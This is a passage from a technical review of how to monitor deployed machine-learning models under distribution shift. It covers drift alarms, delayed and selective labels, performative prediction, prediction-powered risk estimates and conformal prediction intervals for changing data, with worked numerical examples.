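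Schirmer and colleagues tested four adaptation methods with a tolerance of five points. On photographs with strong noise, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every method. It also detected a harmful shift in school portraits from later years. It raised no alarm on unshifted photographs or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. They also made a model collapse by setting its learning rate too high, so that it gave every image the same label, and the monitor detected this.

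The assumption behind the bound held in most of these tests, but it failed throughout the test with strong noise when the model did not adapt. Checking the assumption requires labels. Uncertainty was also a poor signal for methods that adapt only the last layer, so Schirmer and colleagues had to replace it with a measure of distance from each class.

### When the monitored scores depend on one another

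Adaptive models can still have problems when labels are available. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting models that use the same errors to adapt and to monitor themselves. At every time step, the model issues a new forecast for the next 96 steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 outcomes used to score them.

This overlap breaks exchangeability even if the model is perfect and nothing changes. In their simplified setting, scores k steps apart have a correlation of (96 − k)/96. One unusual outcome affects 96 scores, so extreme p-values come in long runs that a bettor can profit from.

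Han and colleagues isolated the effect of shared outcomes by simulating a correct model for 20,000 steps per run, with an alarm threshold of 20. Ville's inequality would allow an average of at most 3 false alarms in 60 runs. Two or three runs crossed the threshold when each forecast had separate outcomes, but 58 or 59 did when consecutive forecasts shared outcomes.

They then applied the method to three large forecasting models on five real datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather. The martingales crossed the threshold in all 180 runs with adaptation and in all 45 runs that used the errors of the original, frozen models, so adaptation was not the only cause. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because real data may contain genuine changes.

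Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. In the simulations, this restored the guarantee for a correct, fixed model but not for one that was still learning. On the real data, it reduced the share of runs and starting points with an alarm from about 65% to 4%. Part of that reduction may come from having 1/96 as many scores, which also makes real changes harder to detect.

Adaptation can also hide a change. When Han and colleagues introduced a large, lasting change, a detector tracking the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. The same detector raised none when it tracked the adapted model's errors, because that model had already adjusted to the change. An operator who wants to detect such changes should therefore keep scoring the frozen model alongside the adapted one.

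The response to an alarm also needs testing. In the original system, alarms reset part of the adaptation process and made the model adapt faster. When labels arrived immediately, forecast errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs with the reset and in only one without it.

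## Outcomes that arrive late, selectively or changed by the model

Monitoring a model's accuracy requires labels for a random sample of current cases whose outcomes the model has not influenced. Many systems do not meet one of these requirements. A loan default can take a year to appear, a lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and a hospital alert can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event.

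### Late labels

A lender that predicts default within a year cannot score most predictions until 12 months later, so the error it measures today describes people who applied a year ago. In the thirty-week example, the risk rises from 14% to 20% after week 10 and to 27.5% after week 20. If each label takes ten weeks to arrive, the newest labels in week 30 belong to cases from week 20, and the latest measured risk is 20%. The first labels from the worse period arrive in week 31, and the monitor can detect the change only after enough of them have arrived.

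Bad outcomes often become known sooner than good ones, so using whichever labels arrive first is misleading. After three months, the lender knows who has already defaulted but not who will get through the year without defaulting. Counting everyone else as a good borrower makes the default rate too low, and leaving them out makes it 100%. A fair comparison is between the three-month default rates of new and old loans.

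The lender can also extrapolate from early defaults. If 30% of a year's defaults usually happen in the first three months, and 1.5% of new borrowers have defaulted by then, the forecast for the year is 5%. This assumes that the timing of defaults stays the same. If a recession brings defaults forward so that half happen in the first three months, the true rate for the year is 3%. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) adds that early labels may be unrepresentative, since fraud that customers report quickly may differ from fraud that nobody has noticed yet.

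Solozobov also proposes a score for how far an operator can rely on the available evidence while labels are outstanding:

score = gate × (0.2 × completeness + 0.3 × freshness + 0.3 × reliability + 0.2 × representativeness)

Completeness is the share of decisions with confirmed outcomes, and freshness decays exponentially with the age of the latest labels. The operator can compute both from its records. It has to estimate reliability (whether the evidence still reflects how good the decisions are) and representativeness (whether current inputs resemble the old ones) from proxies such as changes in the inputs, the model's scores or its confidence. The gate lowers the total score if completeness or reliability falls below a minimum. A total score of 0.8 or more counts as sufficient, and one below 0.5 counts as insufficient.

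Solozobov tested the approach on 590,540 online payments over 182 days, with simulated shifts. The proxies detected covariate shift, alone or mixed with other changes, in every monitoring window. They missed concept shift when the inputs stayed the same, as any label-free method must. After 60 days without labels, the score was 0.418 with no simulated shift and 0.242 under concept shift. By this standard, the evidence had become insufficient even without a shift, and an operator could not have told the two situations apart.

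Solozobov set the weights and cut-offs by judgement, and the test used one weak model and five monitoring windows, so a bank cannot use these numbers to decide how long it can safely wait for labels.

### Selective labels

Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants and 5% of those default. Approved applicants who default make up 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% of all applicants. The lender knows nothing about how the other 30% would have behaved. If all of them would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants is 3.5%. If all of them would have defaulted, it is 3.5% + 30% = 33.5%. More data on approved applicants would give a more precise estimate of the 5%, but these bounds would stay 30 points apart.

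The model's error rate has the same bounds. If approval means the model predicts repayment, the model is wrong about approved applicants who default and rejected applicants who would have repaid. But the two rates move in opposite directions, so if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, the default rate is at its maximum and the error rate is at its minimum.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, the overall default rate is at least 5%. A stronger assumption is that applicants with the same recorded features are equally risky whether or not the lender approved them. The lender could then reweight approved applicants to represent rejected ones. But if it rejects everyone below a certain score, reweighting doesn't work for that group because it contains no approved applicants.

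Random approvals identify the missing rate without such assumptions. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 applicants fall below the cut-off, and the lender approves 150 of them at random. If 30 of the 150 default, the estimated default rate below the cut-off is 20%, and the overall rate is 3.5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. The standard error is about one percentage point, so the 95% interval is roughly 7.5% to 11.5%. The lender takes on 30 bad loans to get this estimate. If it won't randomly approve any of the riskiest third of rejected applicants, who are 10% of all applicants, their outcomes stay unknown and the bounds on the overall rate are 10 percentage points apart.

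A random audit serves the same purpose at lower risk when the outcome occurs regardless of the model's decision. For example, a bank that investigates the payments its model flags can also investigate a random sample of the others to find fraud the model missed. An audit cannot show whether someone who was refused a loan would have repaid it, because that outcome never occurred.

Selective labels can also produce a false trend. If the lender tightens its policy and approves 60% of applicants instead of 70%, the measured default rate may fall from 5% to 4% although neither the model nor the applicants have changed.

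### Outcomes that the model changes

Suppose a hospital model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would have a dangerous event without treatment. The doctors treat all 100, and treatment prevents half of the events. The other 30 events happen, so measured precision is 30%, although the model was right about 60% of the patients. If treatment improves and prevents 80% of the events, measured precision falls to 12%. A monitor that counts each alert without an event as a mistake would then raise an alarm because care had improved.

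Other metrics, such as recall, also change. If the model misses 20 further events, its actual recall is 60 of 80, or 75%, but recall calculated from the records is 30 of 50, or 60%.

The most direct remedy is to withhold a small random share of alerts and record what happens to those patients. With 100 withheld alerts, the hospital could estimate the 60% precision with a standard error of about five points, but about 30 preventable events would happen. Withholding alerts is hard to justify once doctors know the treatment works. Running the model before launch without showing doctors its alerts avoids this problem, but measures precision only for that period.

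If the hospital knows from a trial that treatment prevents half of the events, it can correct the measured precision:

precision without treatment = measured precision / (1 − share treated × share of events prevented)

Here the estimated precision is 30% / (1 − 1 × 0.5) = 60%. An error in the assumed treatment effect carries over into this estimate. If the treatment prevents only 40% of events in this hospital's patients, the precision is 50%. The formula also assumes that, without treatment, the treated patients would be as likely to have an event as the others who triggered alerts.

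Looking only at untreated patients is simpler but usually biased. Suppose the doctors treat 70 of the 100 patients, including 50 of the 60 who would have an event without treatment. The 30 untreated patients then have 10 events, which gives a precision of 33% instead of 60%. Comparing patients with the same recorded risk factors removes this bias only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

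Some models avoid the problem because they detect a condition that already exists. If an alert means that a patient has an infection now, a blood test taken before treatment provides a label that the alert could not have changed.

### Retraining on those outcomes

If the hospital retrains its model on these records, the model learns to predict a 30% risk for patients like those it flagged. It may then stop flagging such patients, doctors may stop treating them, and the events may return.

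Perdomo and co-authors gave a general account of this feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. An epidemic forecast, for example, can prompt measures that stop the epidemic, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the expected loss on that distribution:

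PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the data used to judge them. In repeated risk minimisation, the operator deploys a model, trains a new one on the resulting data, deploys that, and so on. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data need not change it.

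Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk without treatment, doctors treat a share of them equal to the predicted risk θ, and treatment prevents half of the events. The event rate is then 0.6 − 0.3θ. If the model first predicts 60%, the event rate is 42%. Retraining lowers the prediction to 42%, so doctors treat fewer patients and the event rate rises to 47.4%. With repeated retraining, the prediction settles at 46.2%, and each round reduces its distance from that value by 70%.

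Perdomo and co-authors prove that repeated risk minimisation converges in this way if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and D(θ) does not react too strongly to changes in θ. If any of these conditions fails, repeated risk minimisation may never converge. Suppose doctors instead treat everyone in the group if the predicted risk is at least 50%, and nobody otherwise. If the model predicts 60%, doctors treat the group and the event rate is 30%. Retraining lowers the prediction to 30%, so doctors stop treating and the rate returns to 60%. The model then alternates between 60% and 30% forever.

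*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, without the conditions on D(θ), that an online algorithm converges to performative stability if its regret (its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight) grows more slowly than the number of cases. In the alternating example, predicting the average of all past outcomes has this property. The prediction settles near 50%, and doctors treat the group in about a third of the rounds. The mixture of rounds with and without treatment is stable, although no single prediction is.

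A stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk. In the first example, with squared error as the loss, a prediction of 46.9% minimizes performative risk, while the stable prediction is 46.2%. More importantly, neither prediction is best for the patients, since treating everyone would lower the event rate to 30%. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a stable model "appears optimal on the distribution it gives rise to". A monitor that compared predictions with outcomes would raise no alarm, because the predicted risk and the event rate would both be 46.2%.

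### What practitioners say is missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects practitioners' views on such problems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with more than 200 participants. Participants complained of a lack of both monitoring standards and high-quality ground truth for measuring performance. They also asked how to tell when a model has become stale, how to set a baseline, and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

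The shortage of labels gets worse as use grows, because human reviewers may not keep up. One participant asked how human annotation should be combined with language models acting as judges. User feedback is a poor substitute for human annotation. Another participant expected people to answer pop-up surveys only when they were unhappy, which would make the answers selective labels. Rao and colleagues also list feedback between people and AI systems as an under-researched area.

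Their report focuses on generative AI and documents opinions. It does not measure how common each problem is or test any monitoring method.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, is one way to combine human labels with a model's judgements. A second model, such as a language model acting as a judge, predicts the label of every case. The operator also obtains true labels for a small random sample:

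R̂ = (1/N) Σ ℓ̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ̃ᵢ)

Here ℓ̃ is the loss computed from the predicted label and ℓ is the loss computed from the true one. The left-hand sum runs over N unlabelled cases and the right-hand sum over n labelled ones. If the predicted loss averages 0.12 over the unlabelled cases, and the true loss is on average 0.03 higher than the predicted loss over the labelled ones, the estimate is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15.

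The estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is, because the labelled sample corrects that model's average error. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the deployed model is wrong in 15% of cases, and the second model detects two thirds of those errors and wrongly flags another 2% of cases. With 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled cases, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the labels alone. Without the second model, it would take about 360 labels to reach the same precision.

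Unlike label-free estimates, this one responds to concept shift. If the error in group B rises while the inputs stay the same, the mean predicted loss does not change, but the correction grows. But the labelled cases must be a random sample of the population the unlabelled cases come from. If only unhappy users supply labels, the correction applies only to cases like theirs.

### A monitor built on prediction-powered estimates

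*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for harmful shift. At each step, the monitor receives some labelled and some unlabelled cases and computes the prediction-powered estimate from them, in place of the average loss on the labelled cases. The rule for raising an alarm stays the same.

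The monitor multiplies each predicted loss by a factor η, which controls how much it relies on the second model. At η = 0 it uses only the labels. The variance is smallest at

η = Cov(ℓ, ℓ̃) / ((1 + n/N) Var(ℓ̃))

which is about 0.76 in the example with 200 labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate η from the previous 60 steps. Because η does not depend on the current data, the estimate remains unbiased.

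They call the resulting limit on false alarms assumption-free, and it holds for any kind of shift and any second model. But it requires a loss between 0 and 1, independent cases, and at least one label at every step, so late labels delay the test. The labelled and unlabelled cases must also come from the same distribution, so selective labels invalidate the test.

With predictions, however, a single estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η instead of between 0 and 1, which widens the confidence sequence. Detection becomes faster only if the predictions reduce the variance enough to outweigh this widening.

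The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is higher than many operators would accept. In one task, a model classified increasingly noisy photographs. In the other, a small language model from 2024 answered questions that became harder after step 200. The table shows the approximate step of each event.

| Task | Risk exceeds the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with predictions added |
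|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Question answering | 280 | 530 | 500 |

Adding predictions shortened the wait by 20% for the photographs and 12% for the questions. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor, which uses no labels, raised no alarm on the photographs during the test.

Detection speed depended on the quality of the second model. On the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the judge and at step 509 with a small Qwen model. With the small model and η fixed at 1, it came at step 528, almost no improvement on using labels alone. In another test, with an inaccurate predictor, detection could be slower with a fixed η than with labels alone, while the adaptive version about matched labels alone.

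Zhang and colleagues also adapted the monitor to labels that arrive only every k-th step. The monitor uses Schirmer and colleagues' bound for the steps in between, so the guarantee again depends on an assumption that the operator cannot check without labels.

### A second model that predicts errors

If no labels arrive during deployment, an operator can train a second model to predict the first one's errors from the inputs. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, argue that this can be easier than predicting the outcomes, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of case that the first one handles badly. Their method has four steps:

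1. Train the error model on labelled data that the first model did not train on.
2. On further labelled data, choose a limit above which a true error counts as high and a threshold above which the error model flags a case. Among the pairs for which fewer than 20% of flagged cases have low errors, pick the pair that catches the largest share of high errors.
3. During deployment, track the share of cases that the error model flags.
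4. Apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to the share of high errors, with a lower bound computed from the flagged share.

The lower bound has the same form as Schirmer and colleagues' bound. It is the share of cases flagged in deployment, minus the share of reference cases flagged despite a low error, minus a margin for sampling error. It is valid only if the running share of cases flagged despite a low error never rises above its reference level. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. Checking this condition requires labels. Like other label-free monitors, this one misses concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. A lender that trains the error model only on approved applicants has a further problem, because the training data contain no outcomes for the other applicants.

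Suppose 20% of reference cases have high errors, and the error model flags 18% of cases, made up of 14.4% with high errors and 3.6% with low ones. With a tolerance of zero, this test would raise an alarm only if the flagged share exceeded 23.6% (20% + 3.6%), plus margins for uncertainty. Amoukou and colleagues therefore add a more sensitive version, which compares the lower bound with the 14.4% of reference cases that were both flagged and high-error. Apart from the margins, this checks whether the flagged share has risen above 18%. An alarm from this version supports the weaker conclusion that cases both flagged and high-error now make up a larger share of all traffic. The total share of high errors may not have risen.

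The researchers tested the sensitive version on 7,273 simulated shifts in four tabular datasets. The error models explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. These figures are not fully comparable, because each monitor had its own definition of harm. By tracking true errors, the researchers found 2,971 harmful shifts under the first monitor's definition and 1,218 under the simpler monitor's.

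On US census data, where the shifts came from real differences between states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the simpler monitor detected 1%. Of the method's alarms, 1.9% were false. The tolerance in this test was zero, so some of the harmful shifts the method missed could have increased error by too little to matter to an operator.

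## Prediction intervals for changing data

A monitor tracks a model's average loss, but a user often wants to know how far off a single prediction might be. A prediction interval gives a range for one outcome, such as 35 to 55 minutes for a delivery. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true outcome. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for building these intervals around any model's predictions. For a classifier, they return a set of labels.

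### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train the model and set aside n labelled cases that it has not seen, called the calibration set.
2. Give each of these cases a score, usually the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Choose a miss rate α, sort the scores, and let q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ (the brackets mean rounding up).
4. For a new input x, report the interval f(x) ± q.

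With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 10 minutes and the model predicts 45 minutes, the interval runs from 35 to 55 minutes. With eight calibration cases, k would be 9, and since there is no ninth error, the interval is infinite.

The coverage guarantee depends on how the new case's unknown score ranks when pooled with the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 cases are exchangeable, every ordering of them is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The interval contains the true outcome if that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time, or more often if there are ties. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes this as a permutation test in which exchangeability allows us to count every permutation equally.

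Nothing in the argument depends on the model being accurate. A bad model gets wide intervals with the same coverage.

### An average over cases

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

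The guarantee also doesn't apply to each group separately. Suppose a delivery company's errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes in group A, which makes up 80% of deliveries, and between 0 and 20 minutes in group B, which makes up the rest. With a large calibration set, q is 10 minutes. The intervals then cover every delivery in group A and half of those in group B, or 90% of deliveries overall. A company that knows the groups in advance can calibrate each one separately. This gives ±9 minutes for A and ±18 for B, with 90% coverage in both, but it requires enough calibration cases in each group and doesn't help groups that nobody identified.

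When coverage differs between groups, covariate shift can change the average coverage. If the mix of A and B moves to 50/50, the ±10-minute intervals cover only 75% of deliveries, even though the model is as accurate in each group as before.

### Weighting the scores for covariate shift

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects this with the same importance weights w(x) that operators use to reweight old test losses. Calibration case i gets the share

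pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares of all calibration cases with scores up to that value add up to at least 1 − α. The new case's own share belongs to a score that nobody knows yet, so the method treats that score as infinite.

In the delivery example, the weights are again 0.625 for group A and 2.5 for group B, and the threshold rises to 16 minutes. Coverage is then 100% in A, 80% in B and 90% overall.

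The proof replaces exchangeability with weighted exchangeability, which requires the joint density of the observations to factor into one weight function for each observation and a function that doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from different distributions have this property, with the ratios of their densities as weights. *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023) lists extensions of the method to label shift, causal inference and survival times.

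Rare inputs can lead to useless intervals. Suppose the weights of 100 calibration cases add up to 100, and a new input has a weight of 50. The new input then has a third of the total weight, which leaves two thirds for the calibration scores. A finite 90% interval requires them to have at least 90%, so the interval is infinite.

The guarantee requires exact weights and an unchanged P(Y|X). Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, notes that operators rarely know the weights and that errors in estimating them invalidate the finite-sample guarantee. Even exact weights don't correct for concept shift. If prediction errors in group B spread out to 30 minutes while the inputs stay the same, the ±16-minute intervals cover only 77% of deliveries.

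### Coverage without exchangeability

Barber and co-authors, in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), bound how much coverage can fall when the data are not exchangeable. Their weights wᵢ lie between 0 and 1, and the operator fixes them in advance, for example by giving older cases less weight. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the guarantee as

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

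Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance d(Z, Zⁱ) is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage.

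Suppose there are 100 calibration cases and conditions changed 50 cases ago. Swapping the new case with one from before the change gives a distance of 0.4, and swapping it with a later one gives 0. With equal weights, the bound loses about 20 points, so a nominal 90% interval has a guaranteed coverage of only about 70%. If the latest case instead gets a weight of 0.95, and each earlier case gets 0.95 times the weight of the next newer one, the loss is 2.7 points. However, this makes the threshold noisier, because the effective sample size falls from 100 to about 39.

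The operator can't compute the bound, because the distances involve the distribution of the new outcome. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, prove that the observed data can't determine the loss term when the calibration scores come from other units, such as other shops or other stocks. They construct two situations in which everything observed before the outcome has the same distribution. In the first, the loss term is zero and the intervals miss with probability 0. In the second, the loss term is as large as it can be and the intervals miss with probability one half. Using the bound therefore means assuming that the heavily weighted cases resemble the new one.

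### Adaptive conformal inference

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that none of these corrections is reliable when shifts can be arbitrary, large and unknown. For that setting, Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It corrects the intervals after each outcome instead of modelling the shift. At step t, the operator builds a conformal interval with a working miss rate αₜ, checks whether it contained the outcome, and updates

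αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and mₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel if one interval in ten misses.

The working rate can't drift away. If it falls to 0 or below, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it reaches 1 or more, the interval is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

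(average miss rate) − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with t = T

The numerator can't exceed max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in size, so

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a starting rate α₁ of 0.1 and a γ of 0.005, the bound is about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, with no assumptions about the shift or the model.

Most of the 0.18 allows for too few misses rather than too many. The working rate can fall at most α₁ + γ below its starting value, so when α₁ = α, Fang notes, the miss rate can exceed α by at most (α + γ)/(γT). After 1,000 steps, this is 2.1 percentage points, so the miss rate is at most 12.1%.

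A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the intervals less stable. At γ = 0.05, the two-sided bound after 1,000 steps is 0.019, but one miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 5.5%, and three misses in a row make the next interval infinite.

### What long-run coverage permits

An operator could achieve 90% long-run coverage without a model by issuing an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) use such intervals in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* to show that perfect average coverage doesn't imply good coverage at any given step. An infinite interval has 100% coverage, 10 percentage points above the target, and an empty one has 0%, 90 points below it. Coverage is therefore off target by 18 points on average, although the errors cancel in the long-run average.

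More realistic methods can hide the same kind of imbalance. In *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured ACI's coverage separately for each hour of the day. When the forecast for electricity demand was the value from 24 hours earlier, hourly coverage differed from 90% by an average of 6.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 expected by chance. Giving more weight to past errors from similar hours reduced the average difference to 3.2 points.

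### Later update rules

Many later methods adjust the threshold directly instead of the working miss rate:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(mₜ − α)

A miss raises the threshold and a hit lowers it. If the scores always lie between 0 and a known limit B, the number of misses over T steps differs from αT by at most (B + η)/η. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) reviews several methods that build on this rule.

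Conformal PID control, named after a standard type of industrial controller, adds two terms. The first is a correction term that moves the threshold up or down as the total number of misses departs from its target. The second forecasts the next threshold from patterns in past scores. Opoku and Banahene note that the long-run guarantee holds even if the correction term has a maximum, provided that this maximum lies outside the range of the scores. The forecast makes the intervals more useful at each step only if the patterns continue. If errors rise every evening, for example, the threshold can go up before the first evening miss.

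Decaying step sizes reduce the constant movement of the threshold. If η shrinks as c/t^(1−β), with β between 0 and 1, the average miss rate stays within ((B + c)/c) × T^(−β) of the target for any data with bounded scores. The threshold also converges to the correct value, and coverage at each step converges as well, if the data are independent draws from one distribution, the score distribution is continuous with a unique (1 − α)-quantile, and β is below one half. The drawback is that the threshold responds slowly to late changes. With β = 0.4, the step at t = 10,000 is about a sixteenth of the step at t = 100, so correcting the same error takes roughly 16 times as many cases.

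Strongly adaptive methods aim to keep their total quantile loss close to that of the best fixed threshold for every stretch of time, not just for the whole period since the start. Quantile loss penalises thresholds that are too low or too high, with the penalties weighted so that the (1 − α)-quantile is the best choice. Gui and colleagues warn that a bound on this loss doesn't by itself imply a coverage guarantee. Other methods run ACI with several step sizes at once and combine the results, so the operator doesn't have to choose a single step size.

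Claims that a new method gives narrower intervals need a controlled comparison. Opoku and Banahene reported that their method, which weights past errors by the similarity of recent patterns in the data, gave intervals 28% narrower than ACI's on electricity demand and 42% narrower on temperature. They later found that they had centred their method's intervals on the previous hour's value and ACI's on the value from 24 hours earlier. When both methods used the same forecast, the interval widths differed by 0.0% on electricity and 0.9% on temperature.

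### The cost of enforcing long-run coverage

A strict limit on the long-run miss rate can make intervals worse when the data distribution has not changed. Suppose an ideal method computes its intervals from the true distribution and has exactly 90% coverage at every step. Over 10,000 independent cases, it will average 1,000 misses with a standard deviation of 30. A rule that allows a deviation of only 8 misses would repeatedly force this method to replace correct intervals with ones that are too wide or too narrow.

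Gui and colleagues work out when this matters. They require the average miss rate to stay within κT^(−β) of the target at every time T, whatever the data. They then count how often a method disagrees with the ideal one about whether the interval contains the outcome. On independent data from one distribution, they prove that the best achievable disagreement grows in proportion to

T^max(1/2, β)

When β is at most 1/2, the limit on misses doesn't change how fast disagreements grow with the record length T, because learning the right threshold from data already causes on the order of √T disagreements. Above 1/2, the limit determines the growth rate. At β = 0.8, a record 100 times longer has about 40 times as many disagreements, compared with 10 times as many without the limit.

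A simple method achieves the best rate. It uses split conformal prediction, except that it issues an infinite interval when a miss would break the upper limit and an empty interval when a hit would break the lower limit. ACI with decaying steps does worse because its threshold keeps moving around the correct value, which makes disagreements grow as T^((1+β)/2). Simulations with 500 runs of 250,000 steps were consistent with these rates.

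This comparison covers only data without shift. When conditions change, the simple method continues to calibrate on all the old scores and makes most of its corrections by issuing infinite and empty intervals. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the intervals informative under drift while enforcing the limit.

### Coverage at each step

Liang and colleagues' training-conditional regret adds up the absolute gap at each step between the interval's coverage probability, given all past data, and the target. Errors in opposite directions can't cancel, so the alternating infinite and empty intervals have a regret of 0.18T. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap per step shrinks to zero.

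Such a guarantee requires more assumptions. The cases must be independent, although their distribution may change, and in the basic version the scores must come from a model trained on separate data. The method, DriftOCP, calibrates its threshold on one block of cases and uses it for the next block, which is three times as long. If coverage within any recent stretch departs too far from the target, it starts again with short blocks. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is of order

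√((N + 1)T) for N sudden changes

√T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3) for gradual change

where V is the total movement of the score distribution, measured by adding up the KS distances between successive steps. No method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. With three changes in 10,000 cases, the first rate corresponds to an average gap of about 2 points per step, ignoring constants and logarithms.

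The constants are large, however. With the alarm threshold used in the proof and a 90% target, the first restart can't happen before about case 17,000, even if every interval misses the true value. Until then, only the scheduled recalibrations correct the intervals. To restart sooner, an operator would need a more sensitive threshold, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Even without any shift, an analyst who keeps adding calibration cases and stops when the interval looks narrow enough will tend to stop when it is too narrow. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction*, prevent this by using a slightly higher quantile of the scores at each step. They show that coverage holds at every possible stopping time if and only if the expected value of the lowest coverage over all times is at least 1 − α.

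In 100 simulated streams of 100,000 cases with a 90% target, the lowest coverage in each stream averaged 83.8% for split conformal prediction and 89.0% for the paper's method. The theory assumes independent draws from one distribution, so its guarantee holds whenever the analyst chooses to stop but doesn't cover changes in that distribution.

### Missing and late outcomes

ACI can update only after the outcome shows whether the interval missed. Tu and Giesecke study a case in which outcomes for the target may be scarce but outcomes for related units are available. When the Tokyo stock market opens, for example, the day's returns on US stocks are already known. Their method calibrates each interval on the related units' current errors, giving more weight to units whose past features resemble the target's. It also runs the ACI update whenever the target's own outcome arrives, and leaves the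 working miss rate unchanged otherwise.

Where ACI would issue an infinite interval, this method uses the largest current error among the other units. The resulting interval is more informative but can miss the outcome, so the argument that ACI's working rate stays within limits no longer applies. The long-run guarantee therefore needs a further condition on the other units' errors. It also requires outcomes to be missing completely at random, so it does not cover selective labels.

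On four real panel datasets from finance, retail and electricity, the method had higher coverage for the worst-covered units than the other methods tested. Similarity weights helped most when outcomes were scarce, and the adaptive miss rate became more useful as more outcomes arrived.

Tu and Giesecke add that essentially the same algorithm works with longer delays, as long as the delays have a fixed limit. For ordinary ACI with a constant delay of d steps, the earlier argument needs one change. After the working rate reaches zero, up to d more misses can still arrive from intervals that the operator issued before then. The rate therefore stays between −(d + 1)γ and 1 + (d + 1)γ, and the bound for the first T outcomes received becomes

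(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + (d + 1)γ) / (γT)

With the earlier settings and a delay of 100 steps, the bound after 1,000 outcomes is 0.28 instead of 0.18. The practical problem is more serious than this increase suggests, because a lender that waits a year for each outcome would issue uncorrected intervals for a year after any change.

### Why the next interval can always fail

Suppose the delivery company promises 35 to 55 minutes, but a bridge closes just after the van leaves and the trip takes three hours. The company had to choose the interval before the closure, using data that were the same as on any other day, so no calculation on those data could have predicted the delay.

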